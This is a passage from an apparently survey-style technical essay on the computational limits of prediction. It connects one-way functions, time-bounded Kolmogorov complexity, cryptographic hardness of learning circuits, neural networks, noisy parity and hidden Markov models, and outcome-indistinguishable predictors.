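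The construction of a one-way function from the hardness of K^t uses a constant c such that every n-bit string has a program of at most n + c bits. The function takes a number ℓ and n + c random bits, runs the first ℓ bits as a program for t(n) steps, and returns ℓ followed by the program's output. Given an inverter for this function, one can find K^t(z) by running the inverter on ℓ followed by z for ℓ = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The first ℓ for which it finds a valid input is K^t(z).

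The inverter is reliable only on the function's own outputs, which are not uniformly distributed. The function outputs any given n-bit string z, together with the right ℓ, with probability at least 2^−(n+c)/(n+c). A uniformly random n-bit string equals z with probability 2^−n, which is larger by a factor of at most 2^c·(n+c). The inverter therefore fails on random strings at most 2^c·(n+c) times as often as on the function's outputs, and this factor is polynomial in n.

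The proof of the converse must allow for algorithms that sometimes compute K^t incorrectly. An algorithm that was always correct could tell a pseudorandom generator's outputs from random strings, because the outputs all have short programs. But these outputs normally make up a tiny share of all strings, so an algorithm that is right on most strings could be wrong on every output. Liu and Pass therefore construct a generator that lengthens its seed by only O(log n) bits and loses at most O(log n) bits of entropy. Its outputs are common enough that an algorithm with few errors overall must be right on many of them.

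Nandakumar and colleagues prove a similar equivalence for infinite sequences. If one-way functions exist, a sequence's polynomial-time dimension can differ from the rate at which the shortest fast programs compress it. Conversely, if an efficient sampler produces sequences for which the two measures differ by a fixed amount with probability 1, then some functions are hard to invert at infinitely many input lengths.

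If one-way functions do not exist, an efficient predictor's loss on a typical output x of a samplable source D is close to −log D(x). Hardly any outputs have programs much shorter than that, whatever the time limit. A counting argument in Goldberg and colleagues' survey shows that the chance that an n-bit output has a program at least k bits shorter than −log D(x) is at most about n·2^−k. For a million bits and k = 50, this bound is about one in a billion.

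### Continuing the output of an unknown sampler

Universal extrapolation assumes that the predictor knows the sampler. A predictor that doesn't know it can instead extrapolate the time-bounded universal distribution Q_t, which dominates every source with a short and fast sampler. However, an inverter for Q_t fails on a small fraction of Q_t's outputs, and a source with a 100-bit sampler can give those outputs up to 2^116 times as much probability as Q_t does. To fail on at most 1 percent of that source's outputs, the inverter needs a failure probability of about 2^−123 under Q_t, and its running time is polynomial in the inverse of that probability, 2^123.

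For a fixed sampler, this factor is a constant, though an enormous one. It remains polynomial if the sampler's length grows like log n.

The estimate of 2^123 is often too pessimistic. Goldberg and colleagues credit Impagliazzo and Levin, together with a 2023 paper by Shuichi Hirahara and Mikito Nanashima, with a procedure whose running time is exponential only in the *computational depth* of the prefix. The depth of y is

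−log Q_t(y) − K(y),

where K(y) is the length of the shortest program that prints y with no time limit. Depth is therefore the number of bits one could save on y by allowing unlimited time. A run of 1s has low depth because both terms are small, and coin tosses have low depth because both are close to n.

A deep sequence has a short description, but computing the sequence from that description takes very long. Suppose a source repeats a fixed 1,000-bit table. A 100-bit program can compute the table, but only by a search that takes far more than t steps, and every faster program has to contain the table. Q_t then loses about 1,000 bits on the sequence, while K is about 100 bits, so the depth is about 900 bits.

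A compression argument shows why depth determines the running time. Running the inverter with failure probability 2^−k takes time polynomial in 2^k. The prefixes on which it fails have total probability at most 2^−k under Q_t. A program with unlimited time could list these prefixes and assign codewords according to each one's share of the total, which saves k bits compared with −log Q_t(y). Every such prefix therefore has depth at least k, up to a logarithmic term, and the inverter never fails on prefixes of lower depth.

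For an s-bit sampler, the depth can still be proportional to s. In the table example, continuing the sequence could take time exponential in 900, although anyone who had seen the table twice could do it.

### A universal predictor that runs in polynomial time

In 2026 Hirahara and Nanashima removed the exponential dependence on s, under a stronger assumption than the absence of one-way functions. They assume that a randomized polynomial-time program can take any n-bit string x and any time limit t and print, with probability at least 2/3, a number between

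K(x) and K^t(x) + O(log n).

This is a *gap* problem because the program may print any number between the two values. For the deep table sequence, any answer between 100 and 1,000 would be acceptable.

Like an exact program for K^t, such an estimate would distinguish the outputs of any pseudorandom generator from random strings, so the assumption rules out one-way functions. Nobody has proved the converse. If one-way functions do not exist, Liu and Pass's theorem gives programs that compute K^t for *most* strings, but Hirahara and Nanashima need an estimate that is reliable for *every* string.

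The theorem, as Goldberg and colleagues state it, concerns a sequence of m symbols of n bits each, from an unknown source with a sampler of at most s bits that takes at most t steps. The predictor sees the symbols so far and draws the next one. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sequence and a random position in it, the distribution of this draw is within statistical distance ε of the true one. The running time is polynomial in n, m, s, t, 1/ε and 1/δ. Up to logarithmic factors, the sequence must have at least

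m = n²·s/(ε⁶δ⁵)

symbols. The diagonal argument still applies, so the predictor has to run longer than t, but only polynomially longer.

A predictor can be within ε of the true distribution in statistical distance and still have unbounded regret, because its log loss is infinite if it gives probability 0 to a symbol that occurs. Mixing in some uniform guessing prevents this. When the predictor assigns probabilities to whole n-bit strings and half of the mixture is uniform, Goldberg and colleagues bound the average regret by εn plus a constant. For a fixed ε, this bound grows linearly with n, whereas the bound for Solomonoff's predictor is constant.

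### Advice and context

Goldberg and colleagues explain the theorem through a simpler proof, in which δ is a constant. The proof divides the sequence into b blocks of w symbols. For each symbol, the predictor treats all earlier blocks as *advice* and only the earlier symbols of the current block as *context*.

Q_t with advice z is the output distribution of a random program that may read z as an extra input. The output need not resemble z, but it must begin with the context, so conditioning on the context requires an inverter. With advice, the inverter must work for every possible advice string. This also requires more than the absence of ordinary one-way functions, but it follows from the gap assumption.

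Moving the distant past into the advice makes most blocks shallow. In the table example, the first block has depth about 900. From the second block on, a short program can copy the table from the advice in a few steps, so the depth is close to zero.

For other sources, the proof uses two facts that Hirahara and Nanashima derive from the gap assumption. Under the *slow growth law*, the output of an s-bit sampler with running time t has depth O(s) with high probability. Under the *chain rule* for depth, the depths of the blocks, each measured with the earlier blocks as advice, add up to at most the depth of the whole sequence plus O(log t) per block. If there are at least s/log t blocks, their average depth is therefore O(log t).

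At most a fraction δ of the blocks can be deeper than 1/δ times this average, and the predictor stops extrapolating on those blocks when it reaches a time limit. On the others, extrapolation takes 2^(O(log t)/δ) steps, which is t^(O(1/δ)). This is polynomial in t if δ is fixed, but not if δ shrinks as the sequence grows. If t is one million and δ = 0.1, extrapolation would take 10^60 steps even if the hidden constant were 1.

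If the predictor used the whole past as advice, it would not have to invert anything, but its predictions could be useless. The predictor in effect chooses a new random program in each block, which may add O(log t) bits of loss even when the advice makes the source obvious. If each symbol were its own block, the bound would allow a loss of perhaps 20 bits per symbol, while always answering ½ loses only 1 bit per binary symbol. Context lets the predictor keep what it has learned within a block, so it incurs this loss only once for all w symbols in the block.

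The accuracy then follows as it does for Solomonoff's predictor. By a chain rule for the loss of Q_t, the expected regret over all blocks is at most O(s) + b·O(log t). With b = s/log t blocks of w = log t/(ε²δ) symbols each, this is O(log t) per block, or about ε²δ per symbol. The expected divergence therefore exceeds ε² at no more than a fraction δ of the positions. At the other positions, the statistical distance is at most about ε.

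For s = 100, t = 10^6 and ε = δ = 0.1, the sequence consists of five blocks of 20,000 symbols, up to constant factors. The table compares this with the other results, for binary symbols and s = 100.

| | Symbols needed | ε = δ = 0.1 | ε = δ = 0.01 | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's predictor | s/(ε²δ) | 10^5 | 10^8 | not computable |
| Simplified proof | s/(ε²δ) | 10^5 | 10^8 | exponent grows with 1/δ |
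| Full theorem | n²s/(ε⁶δ⁵) | 10^13 | 10^24 | polynomial |

Goldberg and colleagues leave open whether one predictor can combine the best entries in the table. Under the same gap assumption, it would run in time polynomial in all the parameters, including 1/δ, and need only s/(ε²δ) symbols, up to logarithmic factors. It would also remove the factor of n², which is 64 when the symbols are bytes.

### Heuristica and Pessiland

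In 1995 Impagliazzo described five possible worlds that differ in how hard NP problems are and in whether secure cryptography exists. Neither Heuristica nor Pessiland has one-way functions. In Heuristica, some NP problems are hard, but for each of them an efficient program solves nearly all the instances that an efficient process would generate. In Pessiland, some NP problems are hard even on efficiently generated instances. People there could efficiently generate hard puzzles, but not together with their solutions, because a method for generating both would amount to a one-way function.

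In Heuristica, NP problems are easy on average, which makes the gap problem easy for every string, so the polynomial-time predictor of the 2026 theorem exists. In Pessiland, the known results guarantee only extrapolation of known samplers and the slower procedure for unknown ones. The gap problem might be easy there too, since nobody has proved that an easy gap problem makes NP easy on average. According to Goldberg and colleagues, a second 2026 paper by Hirahara and Nanashima determines exactly how much one can learn in each world, but for a different kind of learning task.

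The equivalences show that certain tasks are either all feasible or all infeasible, but not which. A fast method for computing K^t on nearly all strings would make every cipher that relies on one-way functions insecure, so the failure of attempts to break these ciphers is a reason to doubt that such a method exists. The success of machine learning is not evidence against one-way functions. Goldberg and colleagues point out that the theorems require success on every source with a short, fast sampler, and nobody has shown that any learning method in use has such a guarantee or breaks standard cryptography.

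Even if there were no one-way functions, ciphers might stay secure in practice. An inverter that takes k^20 steps on a k-bit key runs in polynomial time, but for a 256-bit key it would need 2^160 steps, or about 5 × 10^22 years at 10^18 steps per second. A universal predictor that relied on this inverter would be at least as slow.

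## Small circuits, hidden Markov models and neural networks as unknown sources

A predictor might be fast if it only had to handle one family of sources, such as small circuits, hidden Markov models or small neural networks. Each source in these families is easy to predict for anyone who knows its parameters. In principle a modest amount of data determines those parameters, but finding them in reasonable time is difficult.

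A circuit that computes a function f from k-bit strings to single bits can be treated as a source that prints a random input, then its label, then another input and its label: x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂) and so on. If the inputs are uniformly random, the source is evaluable, because a list of n complete examples has probability 2^(−kn) if every label is right and zero otherwise. A predictor that knows f loses one bit on each input bit and nothing on the labels, so the regret of a predictor that gives every input bit a probability of ½ is its total loss on the labels. If every function in the class has a description of s bits, an equally weighted mixture of the functions loses at most s bits in total on the labels, however long the sequence is.

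### Learning from examples

Leslie Valiant defined *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning in 1984. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) surveys the subject. The learner receives examples (x, f(x)), where the inputs x come independently from an unknown distribution and f can be any function in a known class. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must output a program h that mislabels at most a fraction ε of new inputs from the same distribution. Both the learner and h must run in polynomial time.

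A learner with unlimited time needs few examples. Suppose it outputs any s-bit hypothesis that fits all m examples. A hypothesis with an error rate above ε fits them with probability at most (1−ε)^m, which is below e^(−εm), and there are 2^s hypotheses. Goldberg and colleagues conclude that (s ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/ε examples are enough to keep the error rate at or below ε with probability at least 1−δ. For circuits with 10,000-bit descriptions and ε = δ = 0.01, this is about 694,000 examples. But finding a circuit that fits them could require trying 2^10,000 candidates.

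An efficient predictor with low regret can be turned into an efficient learner. If the predictor loses at most b bits on m labels and always guesses the more probable label, it makes at most b mistakes. Stopping it at a random position therefore gives a hypothesis with an expected error rate of at most b/m. So if learning is hard for some input distribution, efficient predictors must have high regret. Goldberg and colleagues use a related argument to show that if all short, fast samplers could be extrapolated efficiently, then all polynomial-size circuits could be learned efficiently under every input distribution that has an efficient sampler.

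Some hardness results do not carry over to prediction because they apply only when h must have a particular form. For example, Servedio considers formulas that join three AND-clauses with ORs, and describes how an efficient learner that had to output such a formula could be used to decide whether a graph can be coloured with three colours, an NP-complete problem. Learners that may output other kinds of programs can still predict these formulas well. The results below therefore concern *improper* learners, which may output any fast program.

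### Pseudorandom functions

A *pseudorandom function* has a secret key. When the key is random, an efficient program that can query the function on any inputs cannot distinguish it from a function whose labels are independent coin tosses. Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali built such functions from a pseudorandom generator that doubles the length of its seed.

1. Start with the key as the seed.
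2. For each bit of the input, run the generator on the current seed. Keep the left half of its output if the bit is 0 and the right half if it is 1, and use that half as the next seed.
3. After the last input bit, print the first bit of the current seed.

With 256-bit inputs, this takes 256 runs of the generator, although there are 2^256 possible paths.

Valiant noted in 1984 that an efficient learner for these functions would break them, just as a next-bit predictor breaks a generator. The learner's hypothesis would be right on most new inputs, which is impossible for a truly random function. For a 256-bit key, the mixture loses at most 256 bits in total on the labels, while efficient predictors should lose nearly 1 bit on every label. If one-way functions exist, no efficient learner can predict polynomial-size circuits in general, even when the inputs are uniformly random and the learner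 can also ask for the labels of inputs it chooses.

The circuits can also be shallow. According to Servedio, Moni Naor and Omer Reingold showed that five layers of majority gates can compute pseudorandom functions if products of certain primes are hard to factor. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1, so it is a simple kind of artificial neuron.

### Ciphers inside simpler classes

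Michael Kearns and Valiant found a way to hide a cipher in even simpler functions. In a public-key cipher, anyone can encrypt messages, but only the holder of a secret can decrypt them. An eavesdropper can therefore produce unlimited examples of the decryption function by encrypting random messages. If the function were learnable, she could decrypt other people's messages.

A toy version of the RSA cipher uses the primes 5 and 11, whose product N = 55 is public. Encryption cubes the message modulo 55. The message 7 becomes 13, because 7³ = 343 leaves a remainder of 13, and this gives the example (13, 7). Decryption raises 13 to the power 27, again modulo 55, and the exponent 27 is easy to compute from the two primes. When the primes are large, nobody has published an efficient way to find the message without knowing them.

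Raising a number to a large power seems to require a deep circuit. Kearns and Valiant therefore give the learner a longer input that contains the powers 13, 13², 13⁴, 13⁸ and 13¹⁶ modulo 55, which are 13, 4, 16, 36 and 31. Since 27 is 1 + 2 + 8 + 16, decryption only has to multiply four of these numbers, and 13 × 4 × 36 × 31 leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 55. The learner could have computed the powers itself, so they don't help it. The only secret is which of the numbers to multiply. Logical formulas of polynomial size can carry out this multiplication, so they are hard to learn if RSA is secure. Similar arguments apply to finite automata and to majority circuits with a constant number of layers.

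The result for automata is compatible with LZ78's guarantee against finite-state encoders. Suppose a label follows every 100 random bits, and an encoder with 1,024 states can predict it. Predicting the labels saves about 1 bit per 100 symbols, but the proof for LZ78 allows it to use 25 more bits per phrase than the encoder. The guarantee therefore doesn't require LZ78 to learn the labels until its phrases are about 2,500 bits long, which takes more than 2^2,500 symbols on data like this.

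A *halfspace*, which is simpler still, gives label 1 to the inputs whose weighted sum exceeds a threshold. One can learn a single halfspace efficiently with linear programming. An intersection of several halfspaces gives label 1 only if they all do, and a network with one hidden layer of threshold units can compute it. Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov proved that, if a certain lattice problem is hard, no efficient algorithm can learn all intersections of k^c halfspaces on k-bit inputs, for any constant c > 0. A *lattice* is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the problem is to approximate its shortest nonzero vector. Their inputs also come from a cipher, so the result does not rule out learning from uniformly random inputs.

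*Tight Bounds for Learning Polyhedra with a Margin* (2026) cites a sharper result by Stefan Tiegel. Under similar assumptions, learning r halfspaces, with r at most √k, takes time at least k^(c·r/log r) for some constant c. The same paper gives an algorithm for the case where no input lies too close to a boundary, and its running time nearly matches the known lower bounds for many halfspaces. According to *Learning Intersections of Two Margin Halfspaces under Factorizable Distributions* (2025), it has been an open question for more than two decades whether just two halfspaces with such a margin can be learned in fully polynomial time.

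### Networks with Gaussian inputs

All these results use discrete inputs, often unusual ones. Later work examines whether small networks become learnable when each input coordinate is drawn independently from a bell curve. Most of it concerns *ReLU* units, which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise.

Amit Daniely and Gal Vardi showed how to turn Boolean examples into Gaussian ones. For each bit, the learner draws the magnitude of a Gaussian variable at random and uses the bit as its sign. A ReLU network can recover the signs except very close to zero, where its output has to change continuously. The target network therefore subtracts a large penalty whenever a coordinate is in this narrow zone, which makes its output zero. The learner can also compute the penalty, so it can label every converted example correctly. With 1,000 coordinates and a zone of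 ±0.0001, only about 8 percent of inputs have a coordinate in the zone.

This construction adds two layers. Daniely and Vardi applied it to Boolean functions that are hard to learn if certain very simple pseudorandom generators exist, and so showed that networks with three hidden layers are hard to learn. In *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) extend this to two hidden layers with a construction that adds fewer layers. They assume the hardness of *learning with rounding*, a problem in which one sees random linear equations in a secret vector, modulo some number, with their right-hand sides rounded. They also show that, under standard assumptions, networks with some larger constant number of layers stay hard to learn even if the learner can ask for the output on any input.

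*On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Li, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) extends the limit to networks with one hidden layer, though only when the labels are noisy. It uses a function that rises and falls in regular waves along one secret direction. A sum of ReLU units can reproduce these waves exactly over any bounded range, with one unit for each change of slope. With 10,000 input coordinates there are about 200 waves per unit of distance, so a guessed direction that is off by 0.3 degrees gives essentially unrelated outputs, and the learner can't tell that it is close. If the labels contain a little Gaussian noise, any efficient learner that did slightly better than always predicting the average would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for a lattice problem widely believed to be hard. The proof leaves open whether some fragile method works when the noise is exponentially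 small.

*Information Loss Is All You Need* (Qian, 2026) again considers networks with two hidden layers and exact labels, with inputs drawn uniformly from a finite grid. Its hardness result assumes that lattice problems are hard in the worst case, and it also applies to quantum learners. An exhaustive search could identify the secret from a number of examples proportional to the secret's length. The result is less secure than the older ones because the preprint is more than 130 pages long and only one of its theorems has a computer-checked proof, in AI-generated code.

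*Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) shows that learning a single halfspace whose boundary passes through the origin is hard when the labels can be arbitrary, even if the learner only has to come close to the error rate of the best halfspace. The result assumes the hardness of *learning with errors*, in which the linear equations contain small random errors instead of being rounded. By contrast, *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs* (Zheng, 2026) gives a polynomial-time learner for networks with one hidden layer, no thresholds and only positive output weights. Chen and colleagues had listed networks with positive output weights as an open case.

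| Class | Inputs | Labels | Assumed to be hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial-size circuits | uniform | exact | inverting some one-way function |
| Formulas, finite automata (Kearns and Valiant) | from ciphertexts | exact | RSA and similar problems |
| Intersections of k^c halfspaces (Klivans and Sherstov) | from ciphertexts | exact | short lattice vectors |
| ReLU, three hidden layers (Daniely and Vardi) | Gaussian | exact | breaking simple generators |
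| ReLU, two hidden layers (Chen and colleagues) | Gaussian | exact | learning with rounding |
| ReLU, two hidden layers (Qian) | uniform on a grid | exact | worst-case lattice problems |
| ReLU, one hidden layer (Li and colleagues) | Gaussian | slightly noisy | worst-case lattice problems |
| One halfspace (Huang and Juba) | Gaussian | arbitrary | learning with errors |

Assumptions of this kind can turn out to be false. Servedio recounts that a 2014 paper used a new assumption about random constraint problems to derive hardness results for several simple classes, and that an efficient algorithm soon refuted the assumption. Later papers recovered many of the results from more standard assumptions.

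### Noisy parity

The *parity* of a subset of the input bits is 1 if the subset contains an odd number of 1s. Suppose each input's label is the parity of a secret subset of its bits. With three input bits and the secret subset {1, 3}, the inputs 100, 110 and 011 all have label 1. Let sᵢ be 1 if position i is in the subset and 0 otherwise. The examples give the equations s₁ = 1, s₁ + s₂ = 1 and s₂ + s₃ = 1 modulo 2, so s₂ = 0 and s₃ = 1.

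Gaussian elimination, which solves such equations step by step, computes the mixture over all 2^k parities exactly. As with context trees, this takes little computation even though the number of sources is exponential. If the earlier examples determine the next label, the mixture predicts it with certainty. Otherwise it gives each label a probability of ½. This second case can occur at most k times, so the total loss on the labels is at most k bits.

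This method fails if some labels are wrong. If the label of 110 is flipped to 0 in the example, the equations give the subset {1, 2}. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so this wrong subset predicts labels no better than guessing.

If there are 1,000 input bits and each label is wrong with probability 0.1, a predictor given the subset loses 0.469 bits per label, and the mixture over all subsets loses at most 1,000 bits more in total. Each label provides up to 0.531 bits of information about the subset, so about 1,900 examples should be enough to determine it. A simple way to find the subset is to pick 1,000 examples at random, solve the equations and check the answer against other examples. But the probability that all 1,000 labels are correct is only about 2 × 10^−46, so at a billion attempts per second, success would take about 10^29 years. With 100 input bits,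 the same method needs about 38,000 attempts, so the noise makes the problem hard only when there are many input bits.

Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman found a faster algorithm, which takes 2^(ck/log k) steps for some constant c. According to Servedio, it is still the best known for a constant noise rate, and researchers commonly believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists. If they are right, efficient predictors lose almost 1 bit per label when k is large. After a million labels in the example, their regret would be about 531,000 bits, compared with 1,000 for the mixture.

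### Hidden Markov models

A *hidden Markov model* moves at random between S hidden states and prints a symbol at each step. The probabilities of the symbol and of the next state depend only on the current state, and the observer sees only the symbols.

Prediction is easy if the observer knows these probabilities. The observer keeps a probability for each state, updates them after each symbol in the same way as a mixture's weights, and then uses the transition probabilities to calculate how likely each state is to come next. This takes about S² multiplications per symbol.

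If the probabilities are unknown, a mixture still has low regret. One such mixture gives each state two Krichevsky–Trofimov estimators, one for its transitions and one for its symbols, and sums the resulting probabilities over all sequences of hidden states. The estimators' bounds hold for every sequence, so they also hold for the sum. For 1,024 states and a billion binary symbols, the regret is at most 10.4 million bits, or 0.01 bits per symbol. But the estimators' counts depend on the hidden states, so the algorithm cannot compute them once and share them, as context-tree weighting does.

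A hidden Markov model can generate noisy parities. It outputs k random bits, then the noisy parity of a secret subset of them, and starts again. Its state needs to record only the position, the parity so far and the last bit output, so k = 1,000 takes about 4,000 states. An observer who knows the model predicts each parity bit with 90 percent accuracy. An efficient learner presumably can't, but this barely raises its average loss, because only one symbol in 1,001 is a parity bit. Giving every symbol a probability of ½ has a regret of 0.0005 bits per symbol.

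*Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) proves that, for any hidden Markov model with S hidden states, a predictor that uses only the last (log S)/ε symbols can have an average divergence of at most ε from the predictions of an observer who knows the model. If a symbol is harder to predict from recent symbols than from the whole past, it carries information about the distant past. The future can contain at most log S bits of information about the past, because the past affects it only through the current state. For 1,024 states and ε = 0.1, the last 100 symbols are enough.

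Estimating the probabilities for each window takes far more data. For an alphabet of d symbols, the bound requires a sequence whose length is d raised to a constant times (log S)/ε. With N binary symbols, the windows can be roughly log N symbols long, which gives an error of about (log S)/(log N). For 1,024 states and a billion symbols, the error is 0.33 bits per symbol, ignoring constants, or about 30 times the mixture's regret bound. *Prediction from compression for models with infinite memory* (2024) gives an upper bound of the same form for efficient prediction.

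Sharan and colleagues also prove that efficient algorithms cannot do much better in general. For large alphabets, they describe a family of models on which any algorithm that runs in time polynomial in d needs that much data, up to the constant in the exponent. The result assumes that certain random constraint problems are hard to certify as far from satisfiable. For binary symbols, they show that predicting to within ε takes at least as much time or data as learning a noisy parity on a number of bits proportional to (log S)/ε.

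This dependence on log S comes from models that track several parities at once. Each parity doubles the number of states, so S states can track nearly log S parities. If the model prints (log S)/ε random bits and then the noisy parities, about a fraction ε of its symbols are parity bits. A predictor that treats the parity bits as coin tosses has regret proportional to ε. If noisy parity is as hard as researchers believe, an efficient predictor can do little better on such models than context-tree weighting, which counts what followed short contexts.

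### Hard targets and natural data

The hard functions in these results contain a random key or a secret subset, and the networks that compute them have weights chosen to carry out a cipher, so none of the results concerns typical data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats the theorem on halfspaces as evidence that learning theory needs assumptions about the data, not as a claim that practical networks are unlearnable.

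Small random changes to a network's weights do not always make it easy to learn, contrary to the form of this reply in which only rare, finely tuned weights are hard to learn. *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (2023) shows that networks with two hidden layers and Gaussian inputs stay hard to learn after such changes to all their weights. With one hidden layer, small random changes to both the weights and the inputs do not guarantee efficient learning. Whether networks with entirely random Gaussian weights are learnable remains open.

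Assumptions about the inputs can help much more. Nathan Linial, Yishay Mansour and Noam Nisan showed that circuits with a constant number of AND, OR and NOT layers are learnable from uniformly random inputs in slightly more than polynomial time. Such circuits are close to low-degree polynomials, and the learner can estimate the coefficients by averaging over the examples. By contrast, circuits with five layers of majority gates can compute pseudorandom functions on the same inputs.

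The reply is persuasive for language and images, since networks do learn to predict them, but it doesn't provide a benchmark. A universal predictor for natural sources would need a definition of that class, and the classes of small circuits, small networks and hidden Markov models are all too broad.

### What gradient descent can imitate

If a network fails on one of these sources, the cause might be its training method rather than the source. Parity is an example. Many learning algorithms use only averages over examples, such as the average gradient of the loss. For any single statistic with values between −1 and 1, the squares of its correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1, so at most a million parities can change its average by more than 0.001. There are about 10^301 parities on 1,000 bits, so the average is practically the same for nearly all of them. Kearns used this argument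 to prove that no efficient method based on averages can learn parities, even though Gaussian elimination learns them easily from noiseless labels.

Training on one example at a time is different, because each update can depend on the whole example. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon use this in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020). They prove that if a polynomial-time algorithm learns a random target from a given number of examples and predicts new labels with a certain accuracy, then stochastic gradient descent can train some polynomial-size network to nearly the same accuracy on the same number of examples. The gap in accuracy vanishes as the inputs get longer. Their setup adds one random bit to each input, and the result still holds if every weight update contains a small error.

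The network's starting weights and connections are designed so that training runs the algorithm. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) calls such architectures contrived and notes that they can learn any parity by running Gaussian elimination. It also proves hardness results for gradient training of ordinary networks with one hidden layer.

Because of this universality, the best that any network trained by gradient descent can do is too broad a benchmark to be useful. It is nearly the same as the best that any polynomial-time learner can do, which nobody knows how to compute. The hardness results also apply to every such network, since gradient descent on a polynomial-size network is a polynomial-time algorithm.

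A fair benchmark for a network therefore depends on the source. On noiseless parities of 1,000 bits, Gaussian elimination computes the mixture in polynomial time, so a network that loses far more than 1,000 bits in total on the labels is much worse than a feasible predictor. With 10 percent noise, the mixture's regret is still at most 1,000 bits, but a network that loses 1 bit on every label may be doing as well as any efficient predictor can.

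## Predictors that no efficient test can fault

If a source contains a secret that no efficient learner can find, every feasible predictor has high regret against it. A weaker goal than dominance avoids comparing the predictor with the source. It requires only that no test in a chosen class can distinguish the real outcomes from outcomes drawn from the predictor's probabilities.

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) defines this goal for examples x with a label y of 0 or 1. The predictor assigns probability p(x) to the label 1. A test receives x with either its real label or a label drawn from p(x), and accepts or rejects. The predictor is *outcome indistinguishable* with error ε if, for every test in the class, the probability of accepting differs by at most ε between the two cases. For sequences, x is the past and y is the next symbol.

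Suppose a pseudorandom function with a random key computes the labels. A predictor that always answers ½ then passes every efficient test that does not depend on the key, although it loses 1 bit on every label and predicting with the function itself would lose nothing. A test that contains the key can distinguish the real labels from labels drawn from the predictor by accepting whenever the label agrees with the function. It accepts every real label and half of the drawn ones, which gives it an advantage of ½.

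### What the tests can see

Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board that audits a program for predicting five-year survival. In the weakest audit, the board sees only patients' files and outcomes. In stronger audits, it can also see the program's prediction for each patient, query the program about other patients, or read its code.

Seeing the predictions lets the board detect errors it would otherwise miss. Suppose every patient has a survival chance of ½, but the program gives 0.9 to a random half of them and 0.1 to the rest. Without the predictions, the board sees half the patients survive in both the real and the simulated outcomes, provided the files don't reveal which half a patient is in. With the predictions, it can count the patients who had a prediction of 0.9 and survived. They make up 45 percent of all patients in the simulated outcomes and 25 percent in the real ones. Passing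 tests that see the predictions is equivalent to *multicalibration*, which requires that about 90 percent of the patients with a prediction of 0.9 survive, and likewise for other values, within every group in some large collection.

### Correcting the predictor

An outcome-indistinguishable predictor always exists, no matter how complicated the real probabilities p*(x) are. A simple version of the construction, for tests that take only x and y as input, works as follows.

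1. Start with p(x) = ½ for every x.
2. Look for a test A with an advantage above ε. If there is none, stop.
3. Let a(x) = A(x,1) − A(x,0), where A is 1 if the test accepts and 0 if it rejects. If A accepts real labels more often than drawn ones, add ε·a(x) to every p(x). Otherwise subtract it.
4. Replace any value below 0 by 0 and any value above 1 by 1, and return to step 2.

The number of rounds is limited because each correction reduces the mean squared error E[(p* − p)²]. The difference between the test's two acceptance probabilities is E[(p* − p)·a]. If this is positive, the error after the correction is at most

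E[(p* − p − εa)²] = E[(p* − p)²] − 2ε·E[(p* − p)·a] + ε²·E[a²].

The second term subtracts more than 2ε² and the third adds at most ε², so the error falls by more than ε². The negative case is the same with the signs reversed, and step 4 never moves p further from p*. The error starts at ¼ or less and is never negative, so there are at most 1/(4ε²) corrections, which is 25 for ε = 0.1 and 2,500 for ε = 0.01.

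For example, let a 1 have probability 0.7 at odd positions and 0.3 at even ones, with ε = 0.05, and suppose the predictor starts at 0.5. A test that accepts a 1 at an odd position accepts 35 percent of real outcomes and 25 percent of outcomes drawn from the predictor. Two corrections raise the prediction at odd positions to 0.6. The test's advantage is then exactly 0.05, which is too small to trigger another correction, although the prediction is still wrong by 0.1.

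The finished predictor runs every test that led to a correction and adds up the results, so its size is proportional to s/ε² if the tests are circuits of size s. If the tests can query the predictor, each correction must include copies of the previous version to answer the queries, and the size grows much faster. Dwork and colleagues give these bounds, where d is the number of bits in x.

| The test can use | Size of a predictor that passes |
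|---|---|
| the example and its label | O(s/ε²) |
| also the prediction for that example | O(s/ε²) |
| also q predictions for other examples | s·q^(O(1/ε²)) |
| also the predictor's code, for polynomial-size tests | d^(2^(O(1/ε²))) |

With ten queries per test and 25 corrections, the size could grow by a factor of about 10^25. Much of this growth seems unavoidable. A *k-clique* is a group of k points in a graph, all connected to each other, and researchers believe that the time needed to count k-cliques grows as the number of points in the graph raised to a power proportional to k. Dwork and colleagues construct a source whose labels depend on clique counts of increasing size. A test can check a label for five-point cliques, for example, by querying the predictor about four-point cliques, so it stays fast without doing the full count. But a predictor that passes every test must be able to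 count the largest cliques.

### Finding a test that fails

The limit on the number of corrections doesn't bound the work of finding a test in step 2. Trying every test takes time exponential in the length of the tests' descriptions, and searching faster can itself be a learning problem. While p(x) is still ½, any hypothesis h gives a test that accepts if y = h(x). This test accepts half of the drawn labels, so its advantage is the amount by which h beats guessing. Finding a test with an advantage of 0.01 can therefore require finding a hypothesis that is right 51 percent of the time.

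On parities with 10 percent noise, the test for the secret subset has an advantage of 0.4. The test runs fast, and using it to correct the predictor a few times would remove most of the error. But finding the test means learning the parity, and nobody knows how to do that efficiently.

For some classes of tests, an algorithm can avoid the search. *Defensive Generation* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) considers tests that apply arbitrary weights to a fixed list of numerical features of the past, such as the internal values of an already trained transformer. Before each symbol, the algorithm chooses probabilities that keep the gap between real and simulated outcomes small whichever symbol comes next. For any data, the average gap on any such test after T symbols is at most 4B√(G/T), where B measures the size of the test's weights and G is the largest squared length of the feature vector. With B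 and G equal to 1, this bound is 0.004 after a million symbols. The time per symbol grows only with log T and a polynomial in the size of the alphabet. The guarantee doesn't cover patterns the features don't capture.

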